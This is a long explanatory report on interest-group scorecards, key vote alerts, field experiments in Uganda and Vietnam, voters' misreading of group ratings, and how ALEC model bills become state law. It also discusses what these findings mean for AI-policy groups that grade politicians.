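A scorecard can change a vote only if the legislator knows beforehand that the vote will count, and key vote alerts give that notice. In January 2026 Heritage Action, the political partner of the conservative Heritage Foundation, issued one on an amendment by Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah. Lee wanted to remove all earmarks, sums that members direct to particular projects, from a large spending bill. Heritage Action's *"YES" on Lee Amendment #4236 to H.R. 7148 to Strike All Earmarks* (2026) announced that the vote would count on the group's scorecard. It also gave senators arguments for the amendment, citing a $2 million earmark that Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, had requested for a children's hospital in San Diego.

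The Club for Growth sends its alerts to Capitol Hill before an expected roll call "whenever possible", according to the Club for Growth Foundation's *2025 Congressional Scorecard* (2026). The foundation calculates the scores and keeps some discretion despite the alerts. Members who score at least 90 both for the year and over their careers receive a "Defender of Economic Freedom" award, which they can show to donors and primary voters.

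A low score does not harm a legislator by itself. Suppose a senator's party leaders want a No on an amendment and a group sends an alert urging a Yes. The senator has a reason to switch only if crossing the group would hurt more than crossing the leaders, for example because the group's activists would call the office or its donors would back a challenger. Senators who were nearly undecided should therefore respond most. The alert is only advice if the group has no money or activists behind it, or has never used them.

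Scores can't show whether the threat of a low score changed how legislators voted, because those who gave in to it score the same as those who already agreed with the group.

### Heritage Action's rise and decline

Republicans once took threats from Heritage Action, founded in 2010, seriously. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, Republicans who defied one of the group's alerts in the 2010s could face a flood of calls from activists and, in extreme cases, a primary challenger. The group updated its grades as votes took place, so constituents could complain while a fight was still going on.

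Heritage Action also scored votes on the rule, which sets the terms for debating a bill in the House, while most groups counted only the final vote on the bill. Members of the majority normally support their leaders' rules even when they dislike the bill. Once Heritage Action scored those votes, members had to choose publicly between the group and their leaders. A former Republican leadership aide told NOTUS that this exposed how little control the leaders had over the floor.

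In 2014 Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, lost his primary to Dave Brat, who had cited Cantor's 52 percent Heritage Action score as one reason for running. The score may not have decided the race, because Brat also campaigned hard on immigration, and someone who already wants to run can use a low score to justify it. But other Republicans had seen a powerful colleague with a low score lose his seat, which probably made them worry more about Heritage Action's next alert, whatever had caused the defeat.

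The NOTUS article, written before Donald Trump returned to the White House in 2025, describes a much weaker group. Mike Kelly, a Pennsylvania Republican, scored 49 percent, among the lowest for House Republicans, but Trump had called him a great congressman and helped his campaigns. Kelly said he didn't follow the scores. A former Heritage official said "the teeth are not there" any longer, because a member with a bad score and Trump's approval had little to fear.

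Trump could do what the scorecard had done, but more forcefully. Republican primary voters could rely on his endorsement instead of looking up a percentage, and his opposition could end a career. Many activists who had once made calls for Heritage Action probably followed his lead too. Fewer members expected to suffer for a low score, although the group's scoring was no less accurate than before.

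These accounts come from people with a stake in the question. Ryan Walker, Heritage Action's executive vice president, denied that its influence had waned. Politicians dislike admitting that an outside group sways them. Josh Hawley, the only senator with a perfect score at the time, said he had never changed a vote for a score but was proud of his. Congressional staff still called the group to ask which votes would count.

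Heritage Action's scorecard now measures much of the same loyalty to Trump that displaced it as an influence on Republican legislators. Heritage Action (2026) lists support for Trump's tax and spending law among its key votes, along with cuts to money Congress had already approved. McKinnon (2026), in *Heritage Action Scorecard Reveals Which Lawmakers Are Fighting for Conservative Values*, describes the scored issues as the agenda voters chose when they elected Trump. The group still asks for votes that many Republicans dislike, such as votes against earmarks, which Republicans also request.

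On the other side, the Center for American Progress Action Fund's *New Scorecard Tracks How Often Members of Congress Vote With President Trump* directly measures loyalty to the president by counting votes on his nominees and votes on which the administration had issued a statement of its position. The White House publishes these statements before a vote, so they work much like key vote alerts, but the White House has far more power over a member than Heritage Action does.

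### Evidence from Congress

Interviews can't show how many votes a scorecard changed, even when members say they worried about it. Roberts and Bell (2008), in *Scoring the Senate*, used roll-call votes to analyse how party, electoral considerations and interest groups affected senators' choices. Party leaders generally got the outcomes they wanted, but some senators broke with their party when particular groups announced that they would score the vote.

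That is what one would expect if alerts changed a few members' votes. But groups tend to send alerts on close votes, so a senator might defect because the vote is close rather than because of the alert. Party loyalty has also grown since 2008, so alerts can sway fewer senators.

The evidence on cosponsorship is more detailed. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019), in *Cue-Taking in Congress*, collected nearly 100,000 "Dear Colleague" letters from 1999 to 2010, which House members email to one another to build support for bills. The letters covered 6,633 bills, and for 27 percent of those bills, at least one letter named an interest group as a supporter.

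The researchers measured how well connected each group was by looking at the briefs that groups had filed together at the Supreme Court. Groups scored high if they signed with other well-connected groups. The researchers then estimated how many cosponsors a bill would attract, holding constant factors such as the sponsor's seniority and whether the bill was a major one.

A typical bill whose endorsers had no such connections would have an estimated 33 cosponsors. An endorsement from a moderately well-connected group, such as the Anti-Defamation League, raised the estimate to 38, and one from Planned Parenthood, among the best connected, raised it to 51. To match Planned Parenthood's effect, a sponsor would have needed endorsements from 61 groups of average standing or below.

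Endorsement by a prominent group made no detectable difference to whether a bill passed the House. The number of endorsing groups mattered, but only weakly. A bill had a 9 percent chance of passing with no endorsements, 10 percent with ten and 20 percent with 75. Bills with more cosponsors passed more often, so a prominent group may have helped a little by attracting cosponsors.

Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues attribute the difference to the stakes and the information available. Early on, members have thousands of bills to choose from and little time, so a trusted name helps them decide. By the time of a floor vote they have heard from many sides, and a wrong vote is more dangerous than a wrong cosponsorship, which they can withdraw. The study covers endorsements, not scorecards, though the researchers suggest that some members may cosponsor in the hope of a check mark on the group's annual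 scorecard. The endorsements were also not assigned at random, and a group with a reputation to protect may endorse bills that would have drawn cosponsors anyway.

The nearest evidence on environmental policy concerns lobbying, which often accompanies scoring. *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) covers environmental policy along with healthcare, immigration and trade. Federal law doesn't require groups to disclose which members they lobby, so Serlin and You inferred this from campaign contributions by the groups' lobbyists. Members from more conservative districts tended to be lobbied by more conservative groups. Lobbying had small effects on votes, and on average it moved members slightly closer to opinion in their districts. Trade was a partial exception, because business groups lobbied conservative members from districts that wanted protection from imports.

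If environmental groups mostly approach members whose voters already agree with them, their scorecards may mainly reassure those members that a green vote is safe. The close-election study in the previous section estimated a party effect of 39 to 50 points on LCV scores, which also leaves little room for a group to change many votes on its own.

### Experiments in Uganda

Researchers can isolate a scorecard's effect on legislators by choosing at random whose performance to publicise. They are unlikely to be able to do this with Congress, but two teams have done it in Uganda.

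*Policing Politicians* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2012) reports on work with the Africa Leadership Institute, a Ugandan organisation that published annual scorecards on all 319 elected members of the 2006 to 2011 parliament. The scorecards gave members letter grades for their work in the full chamber, in committees and in their constituencies. The grades measured effort, such as attendance and lines spoken. On average, members attended only 23 of 87 sittings.

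All the members got grades, but a lottery selected 147 of them for extra publicity in their constituencies. The institute told members who had been selected in December 2007, well before the 2011 election. It then held workshops where about 120 people, on average, heard how their member had done and received copies of the scorecard in local languages. If members worried about what voters thought of their work, those selected should have worked harder than the rest.

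On a scale of 100, members facing a workshop ranked about 5 points lower than the others on work in the chamber, 2 points lower on committees and 1 point higher on constituency work, but none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The workshops did not make members with low grades more likely to lose, and members who had narrowly earned an A did no better at the polls than those who had just missed one.

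Attendance followed almost the same path among members with and without workshops, and the jumps that coincided with publicity were small and brief. Without the lottery, the scorecard would have looked more successful, because attendance rose sharply over the period and the BBC reported a jump after the first scorecard came out. An early analysis was also encouraging. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) cites a 2007 pilot in which members whose scores were publicised were 50 percent more likely to take part in later sessions.

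In a survey, voters who learned that their member had done better or worse than they thought changed their opinions accordingly. But among those the researchers reached again in 2011, the information had no detectable effect on how they said they had voted. Only 12 percent of people in the final survey said they knew of the scorecard.

Members also tried to counter the workshops. Some got local officials to refuse cooperation or sent the police to stop a workshop. About a quarter of members attended and half sent a representative. On some measures, the mood of a meeting matched the member's grades only when neither the member nor a representative was there. People in constituencies with workshops guessed their member's performance less accurately than people elsewhere. The typical winner in 2011 also had a margin of 19 points, so a few thousand better-informed voters posed little threat.

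The second experiment, reported in Grossman and Michelitch's *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (2018), covered 408 local government politicians in 20 districts. ACODE, another Ugandan organisation, scored them from 0 to 100 on their legal duties, which included attending council meetings, meeting voters and inspecting schools and clinics. It presented everyone's scores to local officials. For a random half of the politicians, it also held nearly 700 community meetings in 2013 and 2014 and then sent text messages to people who had attended.

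Averaged over all politicians, the meetings again made almost no difference. But in constituencies where the 2011 race had been closer than the median, they produced a 0.17 standard deviation rise in a combined index of ACODE's scores, ratings by colleagues and officials, and help given to schools. The researchers also tested behaviour that ACODE's scorecard did not cover, by offering small grants to primary schools whose councillors helped them apply. In competitive areas, councillors who faced meetings completed applications for 2.1 schools on average, compared with 1.4 for the others. The quality of schools and health centres did not change, probably because one councillor has little control over it.

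The timing suggests that fear of voters caused the improvement. It appeared in the years when ACODE presented the scores to constituents but was not detectable in the last year, when ACODE presented them only to officials. The researchers did not assign competitiveness at random, so something else about the competitive constituencies could explain part of the difference. They also counted a constituency as competitive if the margin was less than 22 points, which includes seats that American analysts would call safe.

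### Vietnam, and what carries over to Congress

Vietnam's single ruling party controls who may stand for the National Assembly. Malesky and colleagues worked with VietnamNet, a popular online newspaper, to create web pages for 144 of the 463 delegates, chosen at random. Each page had a scorecard and showed what the delegate had said when questioning ministers. The newspaper updated the pages during the session.

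On average, delegates with pages behaved no differently from the rest. But in the places with the most internet subscribers, delegates with pages asked fewer questions, and their direct criticism of ministers fell by more than 12 percent relative to that of delegates without pages. They were also 10 percent less likely to win re-election in 2011. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had turned against them. Instead, party officials had more often declined to renominate them or had moved them to districts that were harder to win.

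In the World Bank paper *Sunshine works*, Anderson (2013) disputes this reading. The harm appears only at high levels of internet use. In the places where more than 80 percent of delegates serve, the same results predict a positive effect, though it is not statistically significant. Anderson also notes that the two groups of delegates differed before the experiment began. These objections weaken the claim that publicity did harm overall. Anderson accepts the main result, no average effect, which matches both Ugandan studies.

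The results differ mostly because different people could punish the politicians. Ugandan councillors in competitive seats feared voters and worked harder for them. Ugandan members of parliament had large electoral margins and could explain away a bad grade. They also had more reason to attack the scorecard, because national politics carries higher stakes, while most councillors trusted ACODE and wanted it to expand. In Vietnam the party decided who could run again, so the delegates the public could most easily watch became more cautious.

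The clearest lesson for Congress is that scores matter to legislators who could lose their seats over them. In most American districts one party wins easily, so incumbents are mainly at risk in the primary, where a group's members and donors have more influence than they do in November. Heritage Action's decline partly resembles the Vietnamese case, because legislators paid more attention to the Republican Party's leader than to a public rating once he had the most influence over primaries.

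The effect sizes from Uganda don't carry over to American scorecards. The Ugandan scorecards measured effort, and hardly anyone objects when a councillor visits more schools. A member of Congress who wants a better score from LCV or the Club for Growth has to vote differently, which pleases one side and angers another. American groups also don't claim the neutrality that helped ACODE, and their ratings compete with party labels and much other political news. The organisers graded every politician in both Ugandan studies, so the experiments tested the extra publicity, not the grading itself.

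### Stand With Crypto and Fairshake

The cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign is the closest precedent for what AI groups are now attempting, because it combined letter grades with election spending on behalf of a young technology industry. Stand With Crypto, founded by the exchange Coinbase, grades politicians from A (strong support for crypto) to F (strong opposition). Fairshake is a super PAC funded mainly by Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on candidates of both parties in the 2024 congressional elections.

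About $10 million of that went against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost California's Senate primary in March 2024. Around $40 million went to helping Bernie Moreno beat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee and a leading critic of the industry. Most of the advertisements didn't mention crypto, so voters had little reason to connect them with a politician's grade, but members of Congress knew who had paid for them.

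Stand With Crypto's grades relied heavily on statements. It rated each notable statement from "very anti-crypto" to "very pro-crypto", according to DailyCoin's *Harris Loses “Supports Crypto” Tag in Just 2 Days*. The group counted 22 of Donald Trump's 23 statements as very pro-crypto and one as very anti-crypto, and gave him an A. In late September 2024 it gave Kamala Harris, the Democratic nominee for president, a B. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported that many in the industry were enraged.

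Harris's original B rested on one friendly remark at a private fundraiser, the only notable statement on her record. After complaints from people in the industry, the group changed its method within days to require more frequent and detailed statements before awarding any letter, and Harris no longer had a grade. The complaints also show that people in the industry read the grade as something close to an endorsement, so the group risked a backlash by grading an opponent generously. Nothing suggests that the grade changed Harris's policy.

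The problem recurred in 2026, this time with a failing grade and spending against the candidate. White (2026) pointed out that Stand With Crypto had given an F to Juliana Stratton, a Democratic Senate candidate in Illinois, based on one statement and no votes. In the statement she criticised the crypto money spent against her, which by White's count had reached $5.5 million. The industry had opposed Stratton before she got the F, so the grade can't explain that spending and mostly reflected her objection to it.

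The crypto industry did well in Congress after these campaigns. In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill to regulate crypto markets, although their party's leaders on the relevant committees opposed it. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency like the dollar) with many Democratic votes. But members had many reasons to support these bills, including constituents who own crypto, the industry's lobbying and, by 2025, a president who wanted the law.

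We can't tell from this history how much the grades influenced legislators. Coinbase backed both the grades and the super PAC, which pushed in the same direction at the same time, and Stand With Crypto graded so many politicians that there is no obvious comparison group. The grades may have helped by showing politicians which statements the industry wanted to hear. Fairshake's spending is the more likely reason for members to care, because it could hurt their chances of reelection. AI investors have since set up super PACs on the same model.

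### Earning points without changing policy

Members who do respond to a scorecard may look for the easiest way to raise their scores, such as cosponsoring bills. Heritage Action's 2026 scorecard covers twelve key votes and eight "Key Co-Sponsorships", and the group tells members that they can improve their scores by signing on to the listed bills.

If all twenty items counted equally, a member who sided with the group on six of the twelve votes and signed none of the eight bills would score 30 percent. Signing all eight would raise the score to 70 percent without any change in the member's votes, and the bills might never reach the floor. AJP Action's points system, described in the previous section, has the same weakness because it awards more points for a cosponsorship than for a vote.

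Cosponsoring a bill can be more than a gesture. The study of Dear Colleague letters found that bills with more cosponsors passed more often, and a member who has signed may find it awkward to vote No later. But members can also sign a bill because they expect it to fail. If legislators' scores rise after a group starts counting cosponsorships, the group can't tell from the scores whether it has gained supporters or only signatures.

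Members can also raise their scores with votes that require little sacrifice. Amendments to strip earmarks usually fail because members of both parties request earmarks, so a member can vote for such an amendment, get credit for it and still get the local project. Staff who call Heritage Action are sometimes frustrated that their boss missed a vote that could have raised the member's score, a spokesperson told NOTUS. That frustration has little to do with whether the vote was close.

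Kelly's scores suggest how much depends on which party controls the House. He scored 96 percent, his best ever, in one Congress and 49 percent in the next. In the first, Democrats controlled the House, and Republicans could vote against almost everything without having to govern. In the second, the Republican majority had to pass spending bills that Heritage Action often opposed. Kelly may also have become less conservative, but his party's move into the majority is enough to explain much of the fall.

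Scoring may also discourage compromise. Humphreys and Weinstein cite a 2004 model by David Stasavage in which politicians whose bargaining is public take tougher positions to impress their constituents, even when a deal would serve those constituents better. Heritage Action's scoring of rule votes fits the model well, since a member who privately thought a bill was the best available could still earn points by helping to block debate on it.

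Scorecards leave out some of legislators' work. The Ugandan parliamentary scorecard gave no credit for lobbying ministries on behalf of a constituency, and the researchers worried that members would neglect such work. In constituencies selected for workshops, 52 percent of households had piped water or a borehole, compared with 60 percent elsewhere, and residents rated public services somewhat lower. The two groups did not differ on the other five measures, which covered schools and clinics. With seven measures, one or two could differ by chance, so the differences are only a hint that scoring diverted members' effort.

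### Ratings and the sorting of the parties

American groups have long used ratings to choose whom to support and oppose. In 1938 Labor's Non-Partisan League, a political organisation tied to the new industrial unions, published a table of votes and, some months later, graded about 80 members of the House. Archival notes cited in *More Than a Score* (Charnock 2018) show that the grades followed the table only loosely. Some members with an A had voted with the League on just six of twelve issues, while some with a D had done so on seven. The difference was one vote on a bill to regulate wages and hours. The League also weighed committee positions and whether a member was vulnerable.

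Four years later the Union for Democratic Action, a liberal group, and *The New Republic* magazine named 26 representatives, ten of them Democrats, and three senators as "obstructionists" to defeat. They presented the list as being about winning the war, but it also counted votes on domestic policy that had little to do with the war. Critics noticed that it left out Vito Marcantonio, a left-wing congressman who had opposed the administration's foreign policy during the Nazi-Soviet pact. It included James Van Zandt, a conservative naval reservist who had served in both the Pacific and the Atlantic.

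The Union's successor, Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), and its conservative rival, Americans for Constitutional Action (ACA), turned such tables into the single percentage that scorecards still use. Political scientists later used these scores to measure how far apart the parties had moved. Charnock's archival work shows that both groups wanted to move them apart, into a liberal Democratic Party and a conservative Republican one. Many prominent political scientists of the time wanted the same. Both groups directed campaign help to incumbents with high scores, but ADA favoured liberal Democrats over liberal Republicans, and ACA came to prefer conservative Republicans. Low scores drew attention to members out of step with their party.

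This changes how one should read the old scores. Researchers use ADA ratings to show that liberal Republicans disappeared, but the people who made those ratings were trying to divide the parties more clearly. It is harder to show that the groups brought about this division than that they intended it.

Early attempts to defeat individual members mostly failed, and only three of the roughly 40 House members whom the League opposed in 1938 lost. ADA and ACA had more money and patience, but the parties in Congress drew apart mainly from the 1970s on, decades after the first ratings. By then the Democrats had taken up civil rights, and conservative white Southerners were moving to the Republicans. These changes would probably have divided the parties even without scorecards. The same division appears in DW-NOMINATE, which includes thousands of votes that no group scored.

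This evidence does not fully support the strongest sceptical view, that ratings only recorded a division that was coming anyway. Ratings could have contributed slightly by making it easier for donors and primary voters to find the members who didn't fit, though such a slow effect would be very hard to separate from the larger changes around it. Charnock's evidence supports such a contribution but does not measure it. The size of the Southern realignment and the failures of 1938 suggest that it was modest.

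## What voters make of interest-group ratings

Legislators who worry about a score often worry about how voters will react to it. Many political scientists expected voters to use ratings well, because interest groups follow the roll calls and a voter can read a group's score quickly. Arceneaux and Kolodny (2009), in *Educating the Least Informed*, summarise the claim that people who know little about politics can use shortcuts such as group endorsements to vote as if they were fully informed.

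A voter can learn from a group's ratings even if she dislikes the group. Someone who wants stricter gun laws can see that the National Rifle Association (NRA) gave her representative a high score and conclude that he votes against what she wants. If voters reason this way, one scorecard can inform both sides of an issue.

To draw the right conclusion, she has to know several things:

- what the group wants on the issue
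- what she wants on it herself
- that a high score means the group liked the member's votes
- that the score reflects votes on this issue, and not absences, public statements or votes on something else

Readers often can't be sure of the last item, as McCain's zero from LCV showed. Theorists paid more attention to whether voters know the group's position. They assumed that a voter who didn't know it would ignore the rating, so ratings could do no harm. In *Heuristic Projection*, Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023) quoted more than two dozen works that presented the shortcut argument as the accepted view. They knew of no earlier experiment that had shown people real groups' ratings of real politicians without adding other information.

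### What people know about the groups

In October 2017, Broockman and his coauthors asked 3,178 Americans to place interest groups on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Each person rated two groups drawn at random from the 45 that had raised the most campaign money in 2016. About 40 percent answered "don't know", and another 15 percent chose the midpoint, which people often do when they have no opinion. Respondents called liberal groups liberal only about 10 percentage points more often than they called conservative groups liberal.

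Voters' mistakes tended to match their own ideology. Although they all rated the same groups, liberals most often chose liberal, moderates most often chose moderate and conservatives most often chose conservative. Liberals were more likely to call a conservative group liberal or moderate than to call it conservative. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who lack information about others tend to assume that others agree with them.

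Fundraising is an imperfect measure of how well known a group is, and the 45 groups included obscure ones such as Joe PAC, the political committee of a single congressman. Their inclusion probably understates what voters know about the groups with well-known scorecards. But respondents did only slightly better in a supplementary test, in which they saw the names of two opposing groups and had to say which one favoured a policy. While 76 percent knew whether the NRA or the Brady Campaign to Prevent Gun Violence supported background checks, only 55 percent could tell whether LCV or the Committee for the Preservation of Capitalism wanted fewer limits on greenhouse gases, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

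### Real ratings of real representatives

The researchers then tested what people do with a rating by surveying 3,958 people in February 2018 and 3,892 in March 2020. They noticed signs of projection only after the 2018 survey, so they publicly registered their predictions before repeating the tests in 2020.

Respondents first said how they would vote on eight or nine bills that had come before Congress. The survey used their ZIP code to identify their House representative and gave the representative's name and party. It then showed one real rating of the representative, chosen at random from those available, such as 95 out of 100 from LCV. Only a quarter of the sample saw a rating in 2018, but everyone did in 2020. Finally, respondents guessed how their representative had voted on the same bills and said how much they supported the representative. The study used 17 groups and paired each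 with a bill close to its main concern. The bill paired with LCV would have allowed people to spray pesticides near water without a permit.

Seeing a rating barely helped people guess the vote. Those who saw none got 68 percent of the votes right, against 50 percent for guessing at random, probably largely because they knew the member's party. Seeing the relevant group's rating lowered accuracy on its bill by 0.3 percentage points in 2018, which is indistinguishable from zero, and raised it by 1.7 points in 2020. Almost all of the 2020 gain came from one group, the Human Rights Campaign, which works for gay and transgender rights. Even respondents who got every question right on a short political quiz gained only about 3 points, which could be chance.

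The ratings predicted members' votes well even after allowing for party, and nearly all respondents understood that a high number meant the group usually agreed with the member. But most did not know what the group wanted.

The ratings did affect what voters believed, though. People who saw a high score thought their representative agreed with them on 0.36 more bills, out of eight or nine, than people who saw a low one. That is equivalent to more than one person in three believing that the member agreed with them on one more bill. For representatives of the other party, the effect was closer to one person in two, so loyalty to one's own party can't explain it.

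Broockman and colleagues call this heuristic projection: voters assume that an unfamiliar group shares their views, and they read its ratings accordingly. Suppose a farmer who wants to spray near streams without a permit learns that LCV gave his representative a 95. If he knew what LCV stood for, he would conclude that she probably voted against the pesticide bill, and he would like her less. Because he doesn't know, he assumes that LCV's members think as he does, concludes that she probably voted for the bill, and likes her more.

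Projection may also explain why accuracy hardly changed. A supporter of permits who makes the same assumption about LCV is right by luck, while the farmer is wrong. If the people who see a rating are evenly split on permits, the lucky guesses offset the errors.

The shortcut argument and heuristic projection make different predictions about approval only when the voter and the group disagree:

| Voter and group on the issue | Score shown | Shortcut argument | Heuristic projection |
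|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | High | More approval | More approval |
| Agree | Low | Less approval | Less approval |
| Disagree | High | Less approval | More approval |
| Disagree | Low | More approval | Less approval |

The results were consistent with projection. In both samples, people approved of their representative more after a high score than after a low one, even when the group opposed their own view. In 2020 the difference was 0.15 standard deviations, or about 15 percent of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the same representative. Approval did not detectably depend on whether the rating implied that the representative had voted as the respondent wanted.

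Respondents probably cared how their representatives voted, because in a related experiment, people who saw the actual votes instead of a rating changed their support for the member substantially.

A simpler explanation than projection is that people may respond to a 95 out of 100 because it sounds like a good mark, without forming any view of the group. How people placed the 45 groups supports projection, but the experiments with ratings don't clearly separate the two explanations. Either way, a politician can gain from a score that many voters would hold against her if they understood it.

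### How far the surveys carry over

Broockman and colleagues don't claim to have shown that projection sways elections. Their respondents answered questions minutes after reading a rating. In a real campaign, the effect might fade or other messages might outweigh it. People may also mostly see ratings from groups they already know, or in advertisements that make the group's position clear.

In the Ugandan parliamentary study, grades changed opinions in a survey but had no detectable effect on later votes. This is only weak evidence that such effects fade, because Humphreys and Weinstein could compare intentions with later votes for only about 600 people, and in that smaller group even the immediate effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

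Some evidence from the United States also suggests that people can use an opposing group's support as a warning. During the 2006 elections, Arceneaux and Kolodny ran a field experiment in Pennsylvania, where a liberal group had endorsed Democrats for the state legislature. Its canvassers told people at their doors about the endorsement and the group's support for abortion rights. Republicans who heard this, including some who knew little about politics, turned against the endorsed candidates.

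The canvassers explained what the group stood for, information that most of Broockman's respondents lacked. But a visit involves much more than an endorsement, so Republicans may have reacted to the canvasser rather than the group. Visits on behalf of candidates have backfired in other experiments where no group was mentioned.

In a 2006 survey experiment by Monika McDermott, an endorsement from the AFL-CIO raised support for candidates among liberals, including those outside unions, and lowered conservatives' support for the Democrats it endorsed. The candidates were fictional, so respondents had little else to judge them by. Most voters have also heard of unions, which isn't true of most groups that publish scorecards.

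### Does better information change votes?

A voter who understands a rating still has to care enough to vote differently. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the Metaketa trials, which tested whether giving voters facts about politicians changes how they vote. Seven research teams agreed beforehand to use a common design and analysis and to publish the results whatever they were. Six teams completed their trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The seventh team, in India, did not complete its trial.

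Within two months of an election, each team privately gave randomly chosen voters nonpartisan information about the politicians or parties in office, by flyer, text message or video. The information covered members' work in the legislature in Benin, and misspent municipal money in Brazil and Mexico. Most teams first asked voters what they already believed, so they could tell whether the facts would be good or bad news for each person.

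Voters' beliefs about their politicians' performance were almost unrelated to the actual records (a correlation of 0.05), so they had plenty to learn. Yet across 24,007 observations, the share voting for the incumbent was 0.6 percentage points higher after good news and 0.4 points higher after bad news, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 1 percent of 18,886 variants of the analysis produced a significant effect on vote choice.

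The trials could reliably detect only effects of about five percentage points or more, so they don't rule out an effect of two or three points, which would decide a close race. Three teams also presented the information at public gatherings, where good news had a large effect, though most of that effect came from a single trial.

These results are discouraging for scorecards. The Metaketa information didn't change what people thought of their politicians' honesty or effort, even though it was easier to use than an interest group's rating. Voters of every party dislike officials who misspend money, so nobody had to work out whose side the source was on.

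One randomised study did find that ratings affected who held office. Michelitch, Grossman and Prato, in *Regular and sustained information on incumbent performance improves electoral accountability*, followed ACODE's Ugandan councillors to the 2016 election. The community meetings made councillors with below-median scores 7 percentage points less likely to win again, and those with higher scores 2 to 5 points more likely to win.

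Much of this happened before anyone voted. Low scorers were 7.7 percentage points less likely to run again, and their parties were 10.6 percentage points less likely to renominate them. In places where a low scorer's party was strong, the meetings drew about one extra challenger on average. The Metaketa teams spread their information after the candidates were already on the ballot, which was largely too late for these effects.

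Ugandan party leaders had access to every councillor's score, but they dropped weak councillors more often when voters had also heard the scores. This result may not apply to American groups that score legislators on contested votes, partly because Ugandan parties don't compete mainly over policy.

### Grading for the public or for people who know the group

An AI safety group that grades politicians for the general public should expect many readers to misunderstand the grades. Even after decades of LCV scorecards, people did little better than chance when asked what the group wanted on greenhouse gases. A group only a few years old will be even less familiar. Its name may not help, since a company-funded group and a group that wants strict regulation could both say they stand for "responsible AI". Many voters also have no settled view on questions such as whether developers should have to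 publish safety frameworks, so they couldn't interpret the grade even if they knew the group.

The parties are not yet sharply divided over AI, so voters can't infer much about a member's position from party alone. They could therefore learn more about a member's AI votes from a rating they understood than they learn about environmental votes from LCV's scores.

When voters misread a rating, the group that issued it can benefit. An A may make people who would reject the group's agenda like a candidate a little more, and an F may reduce support among people who would have sided with the candidate. Candidates choose which ratings to advertise, and incumbents' campaign websites list more than ten endorsements on average, so voters are more likely to see good grades unless an opponent publicises a bad one. A group that mainly wants its allies to win therefore has little reason to explain itself.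 Broockman and colleagues wonder whether some groups choose vague names for this reason, but they have no evidence.

A group that wants to inform voters could print its position and the member's vote beside each grade, including in the voter guides that some AI groups publish. People in the surveys responded strongly to actual votes. But an explanation takes more room than a letter grade, and many readers will skip it, so the grade alone will probably reach more people.

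The problem is much smaller when a group grades legislators for its own members and donors, who mostly know what the group wants and agree with it. When they assume the group shares their views, they are usually right. Journalists can ask what a grade means and tell their readers, though the "most liberal senator" ranking of 2004 shows how easily a score spreads without an explanation of its method.

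Grades also threaten politicians less when fewer people see them, as the study of ACODE's scores in Uganda suggested. If an AI group's grades reach only insiders, they would threaten a politician only if the group had members or donors who could affect that politician's next election.

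## How model bills become state law

A model bill saves legislators the work of writing a bill they may already want, whereas a scorecard gives them a reason to vote a particular way. Researchers can trace model bills by searching for copied text, so the evidence on model bills is better than the evidence on scorecards.

### A bill's path through ALEC

Conservative activists founded the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) in 1973. Forty years later, according to *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014), it reported about 2,000 legislators as members, or about a third of all state legislators. Most were Republicans. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, spent two years investigating model bills with USA Today and The Arizona Republic. It found that in 2019 legislators paid ALEC $100 for two years of membership, while most companies paid between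 $12,000 and $25,000 a year. Companies paid another $5,000 for a seat on a task force.

ALEC's task forces, each covering a subject such as tax or energy, write the model bills. A legislator and a company representative usually co-chair each task force. Members debate drafts in private and then vote, and a company's vote counts as much as a legislator's. Drafts that pass go to ALEC's board, which consists only of legislators.

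ALEC's marketing chief, Bill Meierling, told reporters that only legislators can propose a model and that the board turns many down. But Hertel-Fernandez quotes ALEC's policy director as saying that outside companies and lawyers write most of the bills. He also cites a New York Times report, based on meeting minutes, that corporate members sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted. So legislators make the final decision on what ALEC adopts, but companies can stop a draft before that decision.

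ALEC then publishes the model, and a member brings it to their own state's legislature. Its Asbestos Transparency Act, for example, requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to seek money from a compensation trust before they sue a company. The Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators introduced it in at least 32 states from 2012 on and that 12 states enacted it. In Colorado, Republican state senator Jerry Sonnenberg sponsored it at the urging of a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits.

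Sonnenberg relied on experts to explain the bill at its hearing. One was Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. Behrens had testified for ALEC's asbestos models in at least 13 states. He told the Colorado hearing that the bill's only effect was to change when patients had to file trust claims. Opponents replied that the timing mattered, because many patients die within a year of diagnosis, after which their families can sue only for much less. Sonnenberg said later that he hadn't known Behrens worked for the Chamber. Colorado rejected the bill in 2017 and again in 2018.

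A bill's text does not have to name its author. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he took ideas from ALEC meetings and went home to "disguise them a little bit" before calling them his own. Official drafting offices can also hide the source unintentionally. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office said that the office often copies directly from model bills. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the legislature's lawyers a campus speech bill written by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, and asked them to draft it as it stood. The Center for Public Integrity found that more than half of the states keep their drafting files confidential.

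Cosponsors may know even less about a bill than its main sponsor does. Members of the Pennsylvania House seek cosponsors by circulating a short memo that summarises the bill but doesn't include its text or name its author. Thomas Murt, a moderate Republican there, sponsored or cosponsored 72 bills that closely matched models from groups on both left and right, more than any other state legislator in the country. He was the main sponsor of only one, a workplace smoking ban from a liberal group. Murt said the number stunned him. He also said he would never support limiting asbestos victims' right to sue, but one of the 72 bills protected a company from asbestos claims.

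### Other sources of model bills

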